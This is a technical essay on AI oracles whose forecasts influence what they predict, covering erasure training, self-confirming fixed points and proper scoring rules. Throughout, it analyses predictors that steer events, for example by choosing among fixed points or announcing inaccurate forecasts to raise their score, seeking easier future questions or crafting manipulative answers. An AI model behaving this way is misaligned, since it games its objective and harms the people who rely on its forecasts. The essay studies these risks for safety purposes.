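Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its own answer and the world it is predicting. The rule that predicts a copy of itself is consequence-blind because it models how an answer will move the founder's investors but doesn't treat that answer as its own choice. The score maximizer isn't consequence-blind. Neither is the truthful reporter, which has to account for its own effect to find an answer that stays true, even though it doesn't rank the effects.

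They think safety depends on this property, because a predictor that can't model its own influence can't use it, for good or ill. They doubt that the property will arise by default, and know of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

An oracle that predicts a world where nobody reads its answer is not necessarily consequence-blind, because it may still choose the answer for its effect on the people who do read it. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who has to say whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The answer can't affect the fictional world, but the person may still pick the one their friends will like best. Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer exactly to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

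That point about definitions is correct, but it understates what random erasure does. If a model couldn't tell erased episodes from read ones, and it distorted its description of the unread world to please its readers, it would distort it in erased episodes too. In those episodes the answer really does go unread, so the distortion shows up as error. The Harry Potter problem returns only for inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover.

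The same reasoning helps with some other models that tie on training loss. A model might aim to maximize its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, which would give it a reason to bring about a steady supply of easy questions. Or it might aim to minimize its total error, which it could do by not being asked anything. If past answers never influenced later questions, as in historical records, such a model has the same loss as one that aims only to answer the current question accurately. When the model can't detect erasure, giving up accuracy now to get easier questions later would make some of the scored answers worse, so training discourages it. If the model can identify the read episodes, it can give up accuracy in those without increasing its training loss.

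Answers can also be connected without going through readers. If copies of the same model answer related questions, their answers will tend to be correlated even though none of them causes the others. A model that takes this into account could treat its own answer as evidence about what its copies are saying, and choose accordingly. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces models that ignore such correlations, but point out that a smart model could look conventional on training data and still exploit them where that helped it.

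### Knowing about the readers

A model can arrive at the erased-world answer in two ways. It may know that people will read its answer but still aim to describe the world in which they don't. Or it may believe that nobody will read it. Rubi and Johannes call the first a counterfactual objective and attribute the second to a counterfactual world model. I'll call the second "mistaken belief", because the belief is false in a read episode.

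A model with the counterfactual objective and a model that mistakenly believes its answers go unread are indistinguishable in erased episodes. They also agree in read episodes until something corrects the mistaken belief. For example, suppose both models are given a newspaper that quotes the oracle's forecast from last week and describes the market's reaction. The model with the counterfactual objective learns something about the news but still forecasts what would happen if its answer went unread. The other model learns that it has readers, so its honest forecasts begin to take them into account, and it becomes a truthful reporter without any change in its weights.

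Rubi and Johannes nevertheless prefer the mistaken belief, because a model that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try. They concede that this belief is much harder to produce. Someone would have to find and remove the part of the model that represents its own situation, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer the facts. It might infer them just from the fact that machines can make predictions. Preventing this seems close to hopeless for any model that is given news. It is sounder to aim for an objective that still works when the model knows it can affect the world, even though the model could in principle use that influence.

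Another reason they distrust a counterfactual objective is that, if nobody can check a description of a counterfactual world, training may favour a version that is easy to predict over one that is realistic. This is a fair objection to asking about a world in which oracles were never invented, but it has little force against erasure, because the operators produce the unread world whenever the coin flip selects erasure, and score the model against it.

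Designers can also write the objective by hand instead of leaving it to training, which avoids the question of how training generalizes. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman moves the erasures into the planning world, the model of events that the system uses to work out an answer. Nobody ever sees the answer in that model, so people can read every real answer. However, the designers need a world model in which they can find and disable the part that represents people reading the answer.

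### Where would the model learn f?

Three of the four tied rules use the reaction function, but the erased episodes contain no information about it because nobody reacted to an answer in any of them. The training data is the same whether investors ignore the oracle or believe everything it says.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), worked out when the effect of predictions is identifiable. In their setup, a system receives features x, announces a prediction p, and then records an outcome that depends on both. They want to know the average outcome for a person with features x if someone sets the prediction to p. This is the reaction function, with a separate curve for each x.

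Even data in which people did react to predictions may not show how predictions affect outcomes. If the system computes its prediction p from x by a fixed rule, each x only ever occurs with one p, so the data can't show what the outcome would have been with a different p. Suppose that the outcome is x + 0.5p and that the system always announces p = x. Every recorded outcome is then 1.5x. An analyst could conclude that the outcome is 1.5x and predictions have no effect, or that it is 1.5p and x has no direct effect. Both conclusions fit the data perfectly but are wrong about what would happen if the system announced anything other than x. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, the effect of predictions can't be identified from data produced by a deterministic predictor.

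Adding random noise to the system's announcements fixes this, because people with the same features then hear different predictions, and the difference in their outcomes is the effect of the prediction. The paper finds that the effect can also be recovered if the system's rule is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcome, or if the predictions come in discrete steps, so that similar people fall on either side of a threshold. Both of these alternatives need assumptions about how the features and the prediction combine. In simulations built on census income data, with 200,000 records, all three approaches let a standard learning method recover the effect well enough to match a model trained under the new conditions. A small amount of noise was enough. But when the predictor was deterministic and linear, giving the learner the past predictions made it worse than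 leaving them out, because it attributed everything to them.

An oracle's operators can learn less from the read episodes than it seems. If they kept a log of every published answer and what followed, and an erasure-trained model told the founder 0.4, the log would show what happened after 0.4 but not what would have happened after 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reaction to other reports when only the report made gets an outcome. The operators could find out by announcing random numbers, but then they would be misleading the people they serve. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make the same point about lenders, who would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how a credit score affects repayment, which regulators wouldn't allow. Training the oracle on such a log would also mean that it was no longer trained only on unread answers.

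Bengio and colleagues propose another source of variation, meant to help a predictor estimate what would happen if the system released a given answer. They would set up toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, then add the results to the training data. These results are treated as ordinary observations, so training stays consequence-invariant. The resulting model should be able to predict that forecasts have effects, and perhaps roughly how large they are. But data on how people respond to forecasts in a harmless game may not be enough to predict how a nervous venture capitalist would respond. The framework assumes that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, which is reasonable for physics but less safe for an audience that has never had an oracle before.

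A model with wide knowledge can also draw on the history of other people's forecasts, including what happened after downgrades, election polls and profit warnings. Erased episodes may contain many of these, since hiding the oracle's answer doesn't stop other people from publishing theirs. So a capable model would probably form a prediction of how the founder's investors would react to a bleak number. But that prediction would rest on analogy, and no training episode would have tested it on the oracle's own readers.

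Small errors in estimating the founder's chances can matter a great deal, because her curve is only slightly above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9. A truthful reporter that underestimated her chances by one percentage point at every announcement would find only one fixed point, at about 0.08, and would miss the two optimistic ones.

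## Which fixed point does a predictor reach if it only reports its beliefs?

A truthful reporter that knows people will read its answer could tell the founder 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. It doesn't compare the scores of these three answers, so which one it gives depends on how it searches, and often on where the search begins.

### Adjusting the answer but not the belief

Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, who also wrote *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe the truthful reporter as a predictor with a stop-gradient, a term from machine-learning software. During training, the software computes a gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly, and adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Engineers can put a stop-gradient on any quantity in the calculation. The software then uses the quantity's current value but treats it as a constant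 when computing the gradient, so it doesn't adjust the network to improve the score by changing that quantity.

In a truthful reporter, the protected quantity is the belief about the event. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the event has probability q, and flip the sign of the Brier penalty so that higher is better:

S(p, q) = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

When people read the answer, q is f(p), and raising p slightly changes the score at the rate

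2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) f′(p).

The term 2(f(p) − p) pulls the answer towards the model's current belief. The term (2p − 1) f′(p) comes from the announcement's effect on the event, and it rewards pushing the event towards whichever outcome the announcement already favours. A stop-gradient deletes the second term, whereas a score maximizer acts on both. If the model is considering 0.9 for the founder, the first term is zero, because announcing 0.9 would make the probability 0.9. The second term would be 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.63, so a score maximizer would move higher, while the truthful reporter stays at 0.9.

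A model can behave this way without a stop-gradient in its code. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on data the model can't influence could produce the same behavior. Such a model may learn a good picture of the world and match its answers to it, but it never gains anything in training by changing the world through an answer, so it may never learn to try. Erased episodes are this kind of data. This is still a guess about how the model would generalize, because a model that maximizes its score would have the same training record.

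*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that a language model might take its readers into account because its training text probably includes forecasters who discuss the effects of their own forecasts. The model therefore has examples of that reasoning to imitate, even though its own answers never affected anything it was trained on.

Engineers could also undo the effect of a stop-gradient by accident. Suppose they try many training methods and keep those whose models have the lowest total error in use. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this selection favours methods that produce score maximizers, even if every training step contains a stop-gradient. To avoid this, the operators of an erasure-trained oracle would have to compare versions only on their erased episodes.

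### Why the answer has to be a fixed point

The idea of performative stability comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions which change what they predict. An announcement p* is performatively stable if no other announcement would score better on the outcomes that p* brings about:

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p.

The outcome probability is f(p*) on both sides. The comparison varies the answer while holding its consequences fixed, as a stop-gradient does.

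Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true probability gets the best expected score. Here the true probability is f(p*), so p* is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, p* = f(p*). The founder's erased-world answer of 0.4 is not stable. Announcing it makes her chance 0.31, and against that chance an announcement of 0.31 would have an expected penalty of about 0.213 instead of 0.222. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states the same equivalence for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

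Performative stability is weaker than the stability that gives a fixed point a basin of attraction. For example, the founder's 0.8 is performatively stable, even though repeated correction moves predictions away from it.

Treutlein and Hudson get the same result from a two-player game. One player chooses an answer p and receives S(p, q). The other chooses a belief q and receives −½(f(p) − q)², which is highest when the belief matches what the answer will cause. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The belief player's best choice is q = f(p), and the answer player's best choice is p = q, so an equilibrium requires p = f(p). The founder's case has three equilibria, where both players choose 0.1, both choose 0.8, or both choose 0.9.

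The players could be two parts of one model, one that writes the answers and one that updates the belief. The result depends on the answering part taking the belief as given. If it moved first and anticipated how the belief would respond, it would be a score maximizer.

The equivalence and the game both show what conditions a truthful reporter's answer must meet if it settles on one. Neither determines which fixed point the model will reach or guarantees that it will reach any.

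### Repeated correction and small steps

A model can find a fixed point by repeated correction, replacing its answer p with f(p) over and over. The players in the oracle game do this when they take turns choosing their best reply. If the slope of f at a fixed point is strictly between −1 and 1, repeated correction converges to that point from any start close enough to it. If the absolute value of the slope is everywhere at most some constant less than 1, it converges from any start.

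The other way is to follow the gradient in small steps, with the stop-gradient in place. Under the Brier score each step is

p → p + 2α(f(p) − p),

where α, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets the size of the step. With α = ½ this is repeated correction. With a smaller α, the model moves only part of the way from its current answer to f(p). Near a fixed point p*, each step multiplies the remaining error by about

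1 + 2α(f′(p*) − 1).

The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1. When the slope f′(p*) is below 1, any small enough positive α puts the factor in that range. When the slope is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every positive α, so the error grows. Treutlein and Hudson prove convergence for strictly proper scoring rules in general, given some smoothness and a slope below 1.

Small steps can reach some fixed points that repeated correction can't, where people react strongly against the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle forecasts the probability p of a traffic jam on a bridge. Drivers who hear the forecast avoid the bridge, so the true probability is 1.5 − 2p, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The only fixed point is 0.5, where the slope is −2. Starting from 0.4, repeated correction gives 0.7, then alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. A model that moves only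 a quarter of the way to the true probability each time goes from 0.4 to 0.475, 0.494 and 0.498.

An erasure-trained oracle would have to carry out all of these steps internally while answering a single question, using its own untested estimate of f.

### The founder's starting point

If a model starts from 0.40 and repeatedly corrects its answer using the founder's curve, its answers go to about 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and approach 0.10. If it starts anywhere above 0.8, they approach 0.9. Small gradient steps lead to the same two values here, because f(p) is below p between 0.1 and 0.8 and above p between 0.8 and 0.9.

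| Corrections made | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.79 | Start at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

An erasure-trained model might plausibly start from the erased-world answer, a, because its training has made it good at computing that number. It would then only need to add the effect of its readers, and it would end at the fixed point whose basin contains a, even though a isn't self-confirming itself. Heitzig makes the corresponding observation about his set-valued oracle, which builds its answer up from the same baseline. Since 0.4 is below the threshold at 0.8, the search stays in the lower basin and never reaches the optimistic answers.

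The mathematics is sound, but nobody has shown that a trained model starts from *a*. A model that started at a neutral 0.5 would also end at 0.1. If its starting value were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it would end at 0.1 four times in five.

The starting point can matter much more than it should. Suppose two other founders have investors who react along the same curve, but their erased-world answers are 0.79 and 0.81. Their prospects hardly differ if nobody reads a forecast. A truthful reporter that starts from those numbers and searches until it finds a self-confirming answer would tell the first founder 0.1 and the second 0.9, and both forecasts would come true. An erased-world reporter would tell the first founder 0.79, which would barely change her chance, whereas the truthful reporter would lower it to 0.1 by insisting on an answer that remains exactly true after it is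 read.

The table also shows that a less thorough search would do her less harm. After ten corrections the model would still be at 0.74, and announcing that would leave her with a 0.73 chance. A model that stops as soon as its answer is within 0.01 of the truth would stay at 0.79.

The search has no general bias towards bad news. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its readers react according to

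f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. As on the founder's curve, the middle one is the border between two basins. A truthful reporter that starts from 0.4 ends at 0.1 here as well, but now 0.1 is the probability of a disaster, and the forecast makes the bank safer. The model performs the same kind of search for the bank as for the founder, and whether the result is welcome depends on the event that somebody asked about.

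### Reactions that never settle

Repeated correction can also fail because no fixed point exists. In the example of the government that rescues companies with an announced chance of failure above 0.5, a model that starts from 0.3 would go to 0.8, then 0.1, and then alternate between those two forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recount a more extreme case in which the forecast alternates between 0 and 1.

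Farina and Perdomo show that random choice avoids the problem. A no-regret procedure is one whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single answer in hindsight, judged on the outcomes that actually occurred. They prove that if somebody picks at random from a long series of answers produced by such a procedure, the resulting mixture is performatively stable whatever the reaction function, meaning that no single answer would have done noticeably better on the outcomes that the mixture brought about.

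In the rescue example, a forecaster could announce the average of all outcomes so far. The average rises while it is at or below 0.5 and falls while it is above, so the announcements settle around 0.5 and about half the companies fail. The forecasts are right on average but mislead every company, because a company fails with probability 0.8 if it hears a number just below 0.5 and with probability 0.1 if it hears one just above. The theorem also concerns procedures that observe the outcomes of their announcements, which an erasure-trained oracle could only predict.

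A stable forecast can be hard to compute when an oracle predicts many quantities at once. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty of finding a performatively stable point depends on the strength of people's reactions. With a squared-error loss, that strength is the largest factor by which the reaction can magnify a difference between two announcements. Below 1, repeated correction converges quickly. Just above 1, even with a linear reaction, the problem can become as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method. An oracle that forecasts a thousand share prices together might therefore have to stop at a rough approximation or give up.

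This difficulty doesn't arise for a single probability, because if f is continuous, a model can always find a fixed point by bisection, repeatedly halving the range. On the founder's curve, it would try 0.5 and find that announcing it gives her a chance of only 0.42. Announcing 0 gives her a chance above 0, so there must be a fixed point between 0 and 0.5. The model would then try 0.25, and so on, closing in on 0.1 whatever her erased-world answer was, even 0.85.

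### Other ways a model could land on an answer

Bisection, for example, starts from a point that does not depend on a. Rubi and Johannes, writing about oracles that predict one another, describe a process that keeps trying answers until it hits a fixed point or runs out of computing power. If a model works like this, the order in which it tries answers determines the result. It gives the founder 0.1 if it scans upwards from 0, and 0.9 if it scans downwards from 1. But nobody knows what order a trained network would use, or whether it would search in any recognizable order.

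A model might also avoid the search by cutting the recursion short. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests it could start from a rough guess about what the predictions will be (a prior), or reason through only a limited number of rounds of predicting and reacting. Suppose the model treats every answer from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging f over that range gives about 0.46, so it tells the founder 0.46. Her chance is then 0.37, so the forecast is too high.

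The answer also depends on how many rounds of reasoning the model does. The model that assumes an answer of 0.6 announces 0.54 after one round, 0.47 after two, 0.38 after three and 0.11 after nine. Over these rounds, the answer goes from fairly hopeful but wrong to gloomy but nearly correct. A smarter model may reason through more rounds, which would make its answer more accurate and, in this case, worse for the founder. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the cut-off approach as worrying, though not necessarily dangerous, because it is unclear how the model would choose its prior. The arithmetic is certain for any given prior and depth, but the claim that real models reason this way is conjecture.

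The informal post *Predictors as Agents* suggests that simplicity may also decide which fixed point the predictor reaches. It imagines a powerful predictor in an AI lab that watches through a camera and trains on what happens next. Bob, an employee at the lab, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, so he checks the predictions. If they show Alice denouncing him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him, but if they show her supporting him, he tries to make up with her and she supports him. The post originally argued that the predictor would output whichever story would earn it the best score, but its author later added a note rejecting that argument.

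Suppose the predictor shows a denunciation 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time. People act on what they see, so the lab produces denunciations and reconciliations in the same proportions. The training data then match the predictor's output, so there is no prediction error to shift the shares in either direction. Training may still improve the details of both stories, but it doesn't make reconciliations more common, even if they are easier to predict in detail. The author concludes that the shares will reflect the model's learning bias, with more weight on fixed points that are simpler for it to learn.

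This informal argument has two limits for an erasure-trained oracle. It applies only if the output shows one possible future at a time. If an oracle averaged 0.1 and 0.9 in those proportions and told the founder 0.34, her chance would be only 0.25. The argument also depends on training data in which people have reacted to the predictions, and erased episodes contain no such reactions. A preference for simple answers might still affect how an erasure-trained model generalizes. It is more likely to matter for long written answers than for a choice between 0.1 and 0.9, since neither number is obviously simpler.

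Finally, a model could predict its own answer from what it has learned about its record. It can't look up the answer before computing it, but a rough expectation may be enough. Suppose its news archive describes it as a pessimistic forecaster that is usually right. It expects to tell the founder something like 0.15, calculates that her chance would then be 0.13, and reports 0.13. If the archive describes an optimistic forecaster instead, it might expect 0.95 and report 0.93. Both answers are nearly correct, and both confirm the reputation that led to them.

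If an oracle had so far published erased-world answers, a model that learned this pattern from the archive would predict an answer of 0.4 and therefore report 0.31. If the next version learned from an archive full of such answers, it would predict 0.31 and report 0.23. Each version would move one step further along the founder's sequence, so the search for a fixed point would take years of publication instead of happening within one answer. Like the role of simplicity, this is a conjecture about what models might learn, and no theorem supports it.

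### Harm without a preferred outcome

Treutlein and Hudson see two advantages in a predictor with a stop-gradient. It reports what it believes, which gives people better information for their decisions, and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. But they admit that it may still optimize outcomes while finding a fixed point, and that the consequences could be bad. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

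The danger is easiest to see when the answer is a long text instead of a number. If an ordinary forecast would prove false once people read it, a truthful predictor has to look for a text that its readers would make true. Such a text might be accurate because it strongly influences its readers. *Predictors as Agents* describes an extreme case, a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then act in some very predictable way, though the author isn't sure such a speech exists.

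The way the model searches provides some protection against strange answers. For example, the profit forecast whose digits spell SUPERINT inspires the owner to build a superintelligence. If one digit changes, the message disappears, and the owner reacts as they would to any other large number. A model that corrects its answer gradually would therefore have to start almost exactly on the strange forecast to end there. A more capable model could go straight to it by reasoning about which messages people would act on. The protection also fails if each slightly more manipulative answer is slightly closer to coming true, because gradual correction can then lead to a strange answer.

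Readers may dislike a prediction and still make it come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a forecast that the stock market will fall. Investors as a group would prefer it to rise, but each one who believes the forecast does better by selling, and their sales cause the fall. A predictor that only reports its beliefs could make this forecast even if it had no preference about whether prices rise or fall.

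A self-confirming answer can also be uninformative. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learner who observes how people react can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions influence events. But he also shows that these predictions can be as inaccurate as any the forecaster could have made. Suppose people follow a forecast so closely that f(p) = p for every p. Then 0.5 is a truthful answer but leaves the event as uncertain as a coin toss, while 0 or 1 would be equally truthful and make the outcome certain.

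Treutlein and Hudson conclude that a stop-gradient could make an oracle safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe. The founder's question meets neither condition. It has three fixed points, and a search from a random starting value ends four times out of five at the one where her company will probably fail.

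## Would the predictor choose among fixed points to steer events?

We can't tell from the number alone why an oracle tells the founder 0.1. A truthful reporter that starts from 0.4 announces 0.1 because its search ends there. A predictor that preferred her company to fail would also announce 0.1, but it would be steering, because its choice would depend on the outcome it brings about. Heitzig worries that any rule for picking among self-confirming answers is a kind of discretion, which a capable system could use to favor outcomes it likes. Finding out whether a system does this requires changing the outcomes and seeing whether its choice changes with them.

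### A test for steering

Rewording the question isn't enough. If the founder asks for her chance of failure, her self-confirming answers become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the erased-world answer becomes 0.6. A truthful reporter that starts from 0.6 ends at 0.9, so her company probably fails under either wording. Getting the same outcome both times shows only that the reporter is consistent. A rule of always announcing the lowest self-confirming number gives 0.1 both times, so she probably fails if she asks about success and probably succeeds if she asks about failure. The rule favours neither outcome, but whoever words the question determines which is more likely.

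The testers have to make the swap in the world. Suppose two payment apps, Red and Blue, are equally good, and shops adopt whichever one the oracle expects to win. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the probability that Red wins would both be self-confirming. The testers flip a coin to pick one of the apps, then tell the oracle that this app's owner will send it a stream of easy questions if the app wins. They don't tell the shops, so the reaction function stays the same. If the oracle announces 0.9 for Red however the coin lands, it has a habit of favouring certain names or large numbers. If it favours whichever app the coin picked, it is steering towards easy questions.

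Bengio and colleagues give a general version of this idea. They define a shuffle as a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling a question never changes the predictor's answer.

Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each round. The oracle announces the probability of a step to the right, and any value it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. It could therefore steer the counter towards +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and every forecast would be correct. A predictor that is invariant under the shuffle exchanging left and right could not do this, because if it announces 3/4 at position 3 it must announce 1/4 at position −3, whereas the steering oracle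 announces 3/4 at both.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the condition has gaps. An oracle that steers the counter back to 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries the situation has, and showing that a predictor violates the condition requires finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events. They therefore treat invariance as a specification, not as a practical test of a finished model. A company's success and failure differ in so many ways that there may be no shuffle that exchanges them. Without one, the condition doesn't rule out an oracle that tells every founder 0.9. The payment apps avoid this problem only because the testers built in the symmetry.

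### The best-scoring answer

The score maximizer is the tied rule that most obviously steers. It compares announcements by S(p, f(p)), the expected score of announcing p once people have reacted. As Gneiting and Raftery showed, any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Setting q = p shows that G(p) is the expected score of a truthful forecast of p. For the Brier score with its sign flipped, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. An honest forecaster of coin tosses scores badly, and an honest forecaster of sunrises scores very well.

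If q is f(p), the score changes with p at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p) f′(p).

As with the Brier score, the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards making the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point the first term is zero but the second, G′(p) f′(p), usually isn't, so the maximizer can score higher by giving an inaccurate prediction. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that people may be overconfident for the same reason. If confidence helps you succeed, the most useful level of confidence is higher than the accurate one.

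At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the second term is zero only if the reaction function is flat there or the fixed point is where G is lowest, which is at 0.5 for both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Either would be a coincidence, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring answer.

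The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use this score to train large language models to predict text. The table gives the expected penalties on the founder's curve, and a lower penalty is better.

| Announced p | Chance of success afterwards | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 | infinite |
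| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.050 | infinite |

Under the log score, the best answer is about 0.975, which gives her a 0.944 probability of success. The maximizer overstates her chances by three percentage points because the higher forecast makes her success more certain. It stops short of 1 because the log score's penalty would be infinite if it forecast 1 and she failed. Under the Brier score, 0 and 1 tie for best, so a maximizer would score equally well by probably ruining her or probably making her rich. What happens to her would therefore depend on which scoring rule an engineer had chosen.

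The log-score maximizer chooses its answer for the score, not for her benefit. On the bank-run curve from Oesterheld and colleagues, which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the answer with the best expected Brier score is that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability 0.946, so the expected penalty is 0.054, while no answer near the calm end of the curve has a penalty below about 0.078. The log score also favours the run, with a best answer of about 0.97. A truthful reporter that started from 0.4 would have announced 0.1 and calmed the depositors.

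Rubi and Johannes offer some reassurance. A forecast fulfils itself through the people who hear it, and they won't go along if they can see that doing so would hurt them. Self-confirming answers should therefore tend to look good to their audience, or at least good enough for people to act on them. But Rubi and Johannes concede that people may not see which action causes the harm, or that each person may do better by joining in, as in a bank run.

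Even if it could announce only fixed points, a score maximizer would still favor some over others. In Rubi and Johannes's example, it chooses the self-confirming answer of 80% over the one of 30%. If we swap the event and its opposite, the self-confirming answers become 20% and 70%, and it chooses 20%. The choice follows the more predictable outcome, so this is steering by the swap test, even though the maximizer is indifferent to whether the event happens. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between two others never gets the best score, because G is convex, so the maximizer would never choose 0.8, the middle of the founder's three.

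### When there is only one correct answer

Even with only one fixed point, a predictor that maximizes its expected score can have an incentive to steer events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that announcing probability p makes the event's actual probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only correct announcement is 0.6, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the actual probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, so the predictor announces 1 despite a 20% chance that the event won't happen.

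When people react more strongly to the forecast, the oracle can end up much further from the correct answer. In a construction by Oesterheld and colleagues, the only fixed point, and so the only correct answer, is 0.8. Below it the reaction function has a slope of 0.97, so the event's probability moves almost one-for-one with the forecast. Announcing 0 instead of 0.8 lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.024 and the expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.024. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find an error of only 2.4 percentage points.

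The size of the error depends on the reaction and on the scoring rule. If the best answer p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change is zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = G′(p) f′(p) / G″(p).

For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the gap between the forecast and what happens after it is at most half the steepest slope of f. This limit also holds when the best answer is 0 or 1. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope. However, the distance from the forecast to the nearest correct answer has no useful limit as the slope approaches 1, as the construction with the fixed point at 0.8 shows.

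Oesterheld and colleagues simulated ideal maximizers under the Brier score to measure their errors. With two outcomes and linear reaction functions, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. For five outcomes, they drew 1,000 linear reactions at random and found the best-scoring forecast for each. After they discarded 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, the distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared errors over the five outcomes.) The forecast's average distance from the correct forecast was 0.152. The errors correlated more with how uneven the correct forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly people reacted (0.31). A maximizer has the most incentive to give an inaccurate forecast when one outcome is already the most likely and the forecast can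 make it more likely still.

These numbers describe what a perfect maximizer would announce if it knew f exactly. They don't show that any trained model is a maximizer.

### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope of f is bounded, designers can choose a proper scoring rule under which the best-scoring answer is as close to the truth as they like. Their rule uses the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp), for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K.

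The founder's curve has a steepest slope of about 1.33, so K = 133 would keep the forecast within 0.01 of the truth. But the penalty for a small error is proportional to G″, which grows exponentially. With K = 133, the penalty is roughly four billion times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Training on such scores would put almost no pressure on a model to learn about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

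The exponential rule also leaves the oracle with a preference for the highest fixed point, because G rises with p. It would give the founder a probability of about 0.92, which is good for her, but it would also announce a bank run with a probability a little above 0.9, to everyone else's detriment. With e^(−Kp) it would favour the lowest fixed point in both cases. The repair therefore makes the forecasts almost honest, but the sign of the exponent determines whether a bank run is likely.

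With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give such a guarantee. With two outcomes, the forecast can move only along a line, so a designer can make the penalty for any misstatement large relative to the gain. With three, the forecast can move in more directions, and the proof constructs readers who respond to a misstatement in one direction, where the oracle loses little, by changing the probabilities in another, where it gains a lot. Some error remains under any rule, and while reactions are weak, the error grows at least in proportion to their strength.

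Erased episodes also cannot show which scoring rule an oracle has learned to maximize. Whichever rule the designers used, a model that has learned to maximize the Brier score and one that has learned to maximize the log score both give the erased-world answer throughout training. The exponential rule would make a maximizer nearly honest in read episodes only if the maximizer had adopted that exact rule as its goal.

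### Would erased episodes produce a maximizer?

Random erasure leaves this question open only for inputs that reveal that people will read the answer.

Rubi and Johannes argue that even then, training is more likely to produce a truthful reporter than a score maximizer. Both must estimate how likely the event is. The truthful reporter then gives that estimate, while the maximizer must also work out which answer would score best. Under a proper scoring rule and with no readers, the best-scoring answer is always the original estimate, so training does not reward the extra calculation.

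This is a good reason to expect that a maximizer won't arise from nothing. It is weaker for a model that already compares options by their consequences, such as an AI trained to carry out long tasks, because the model might reuse that ability. A truthful reporter also needs machinery that erased episodes never exercise, to search for an answer that stays true once people read it. Simplicity may therefore favour the erased-world reporter over both the maximizer and the truthful reporter.

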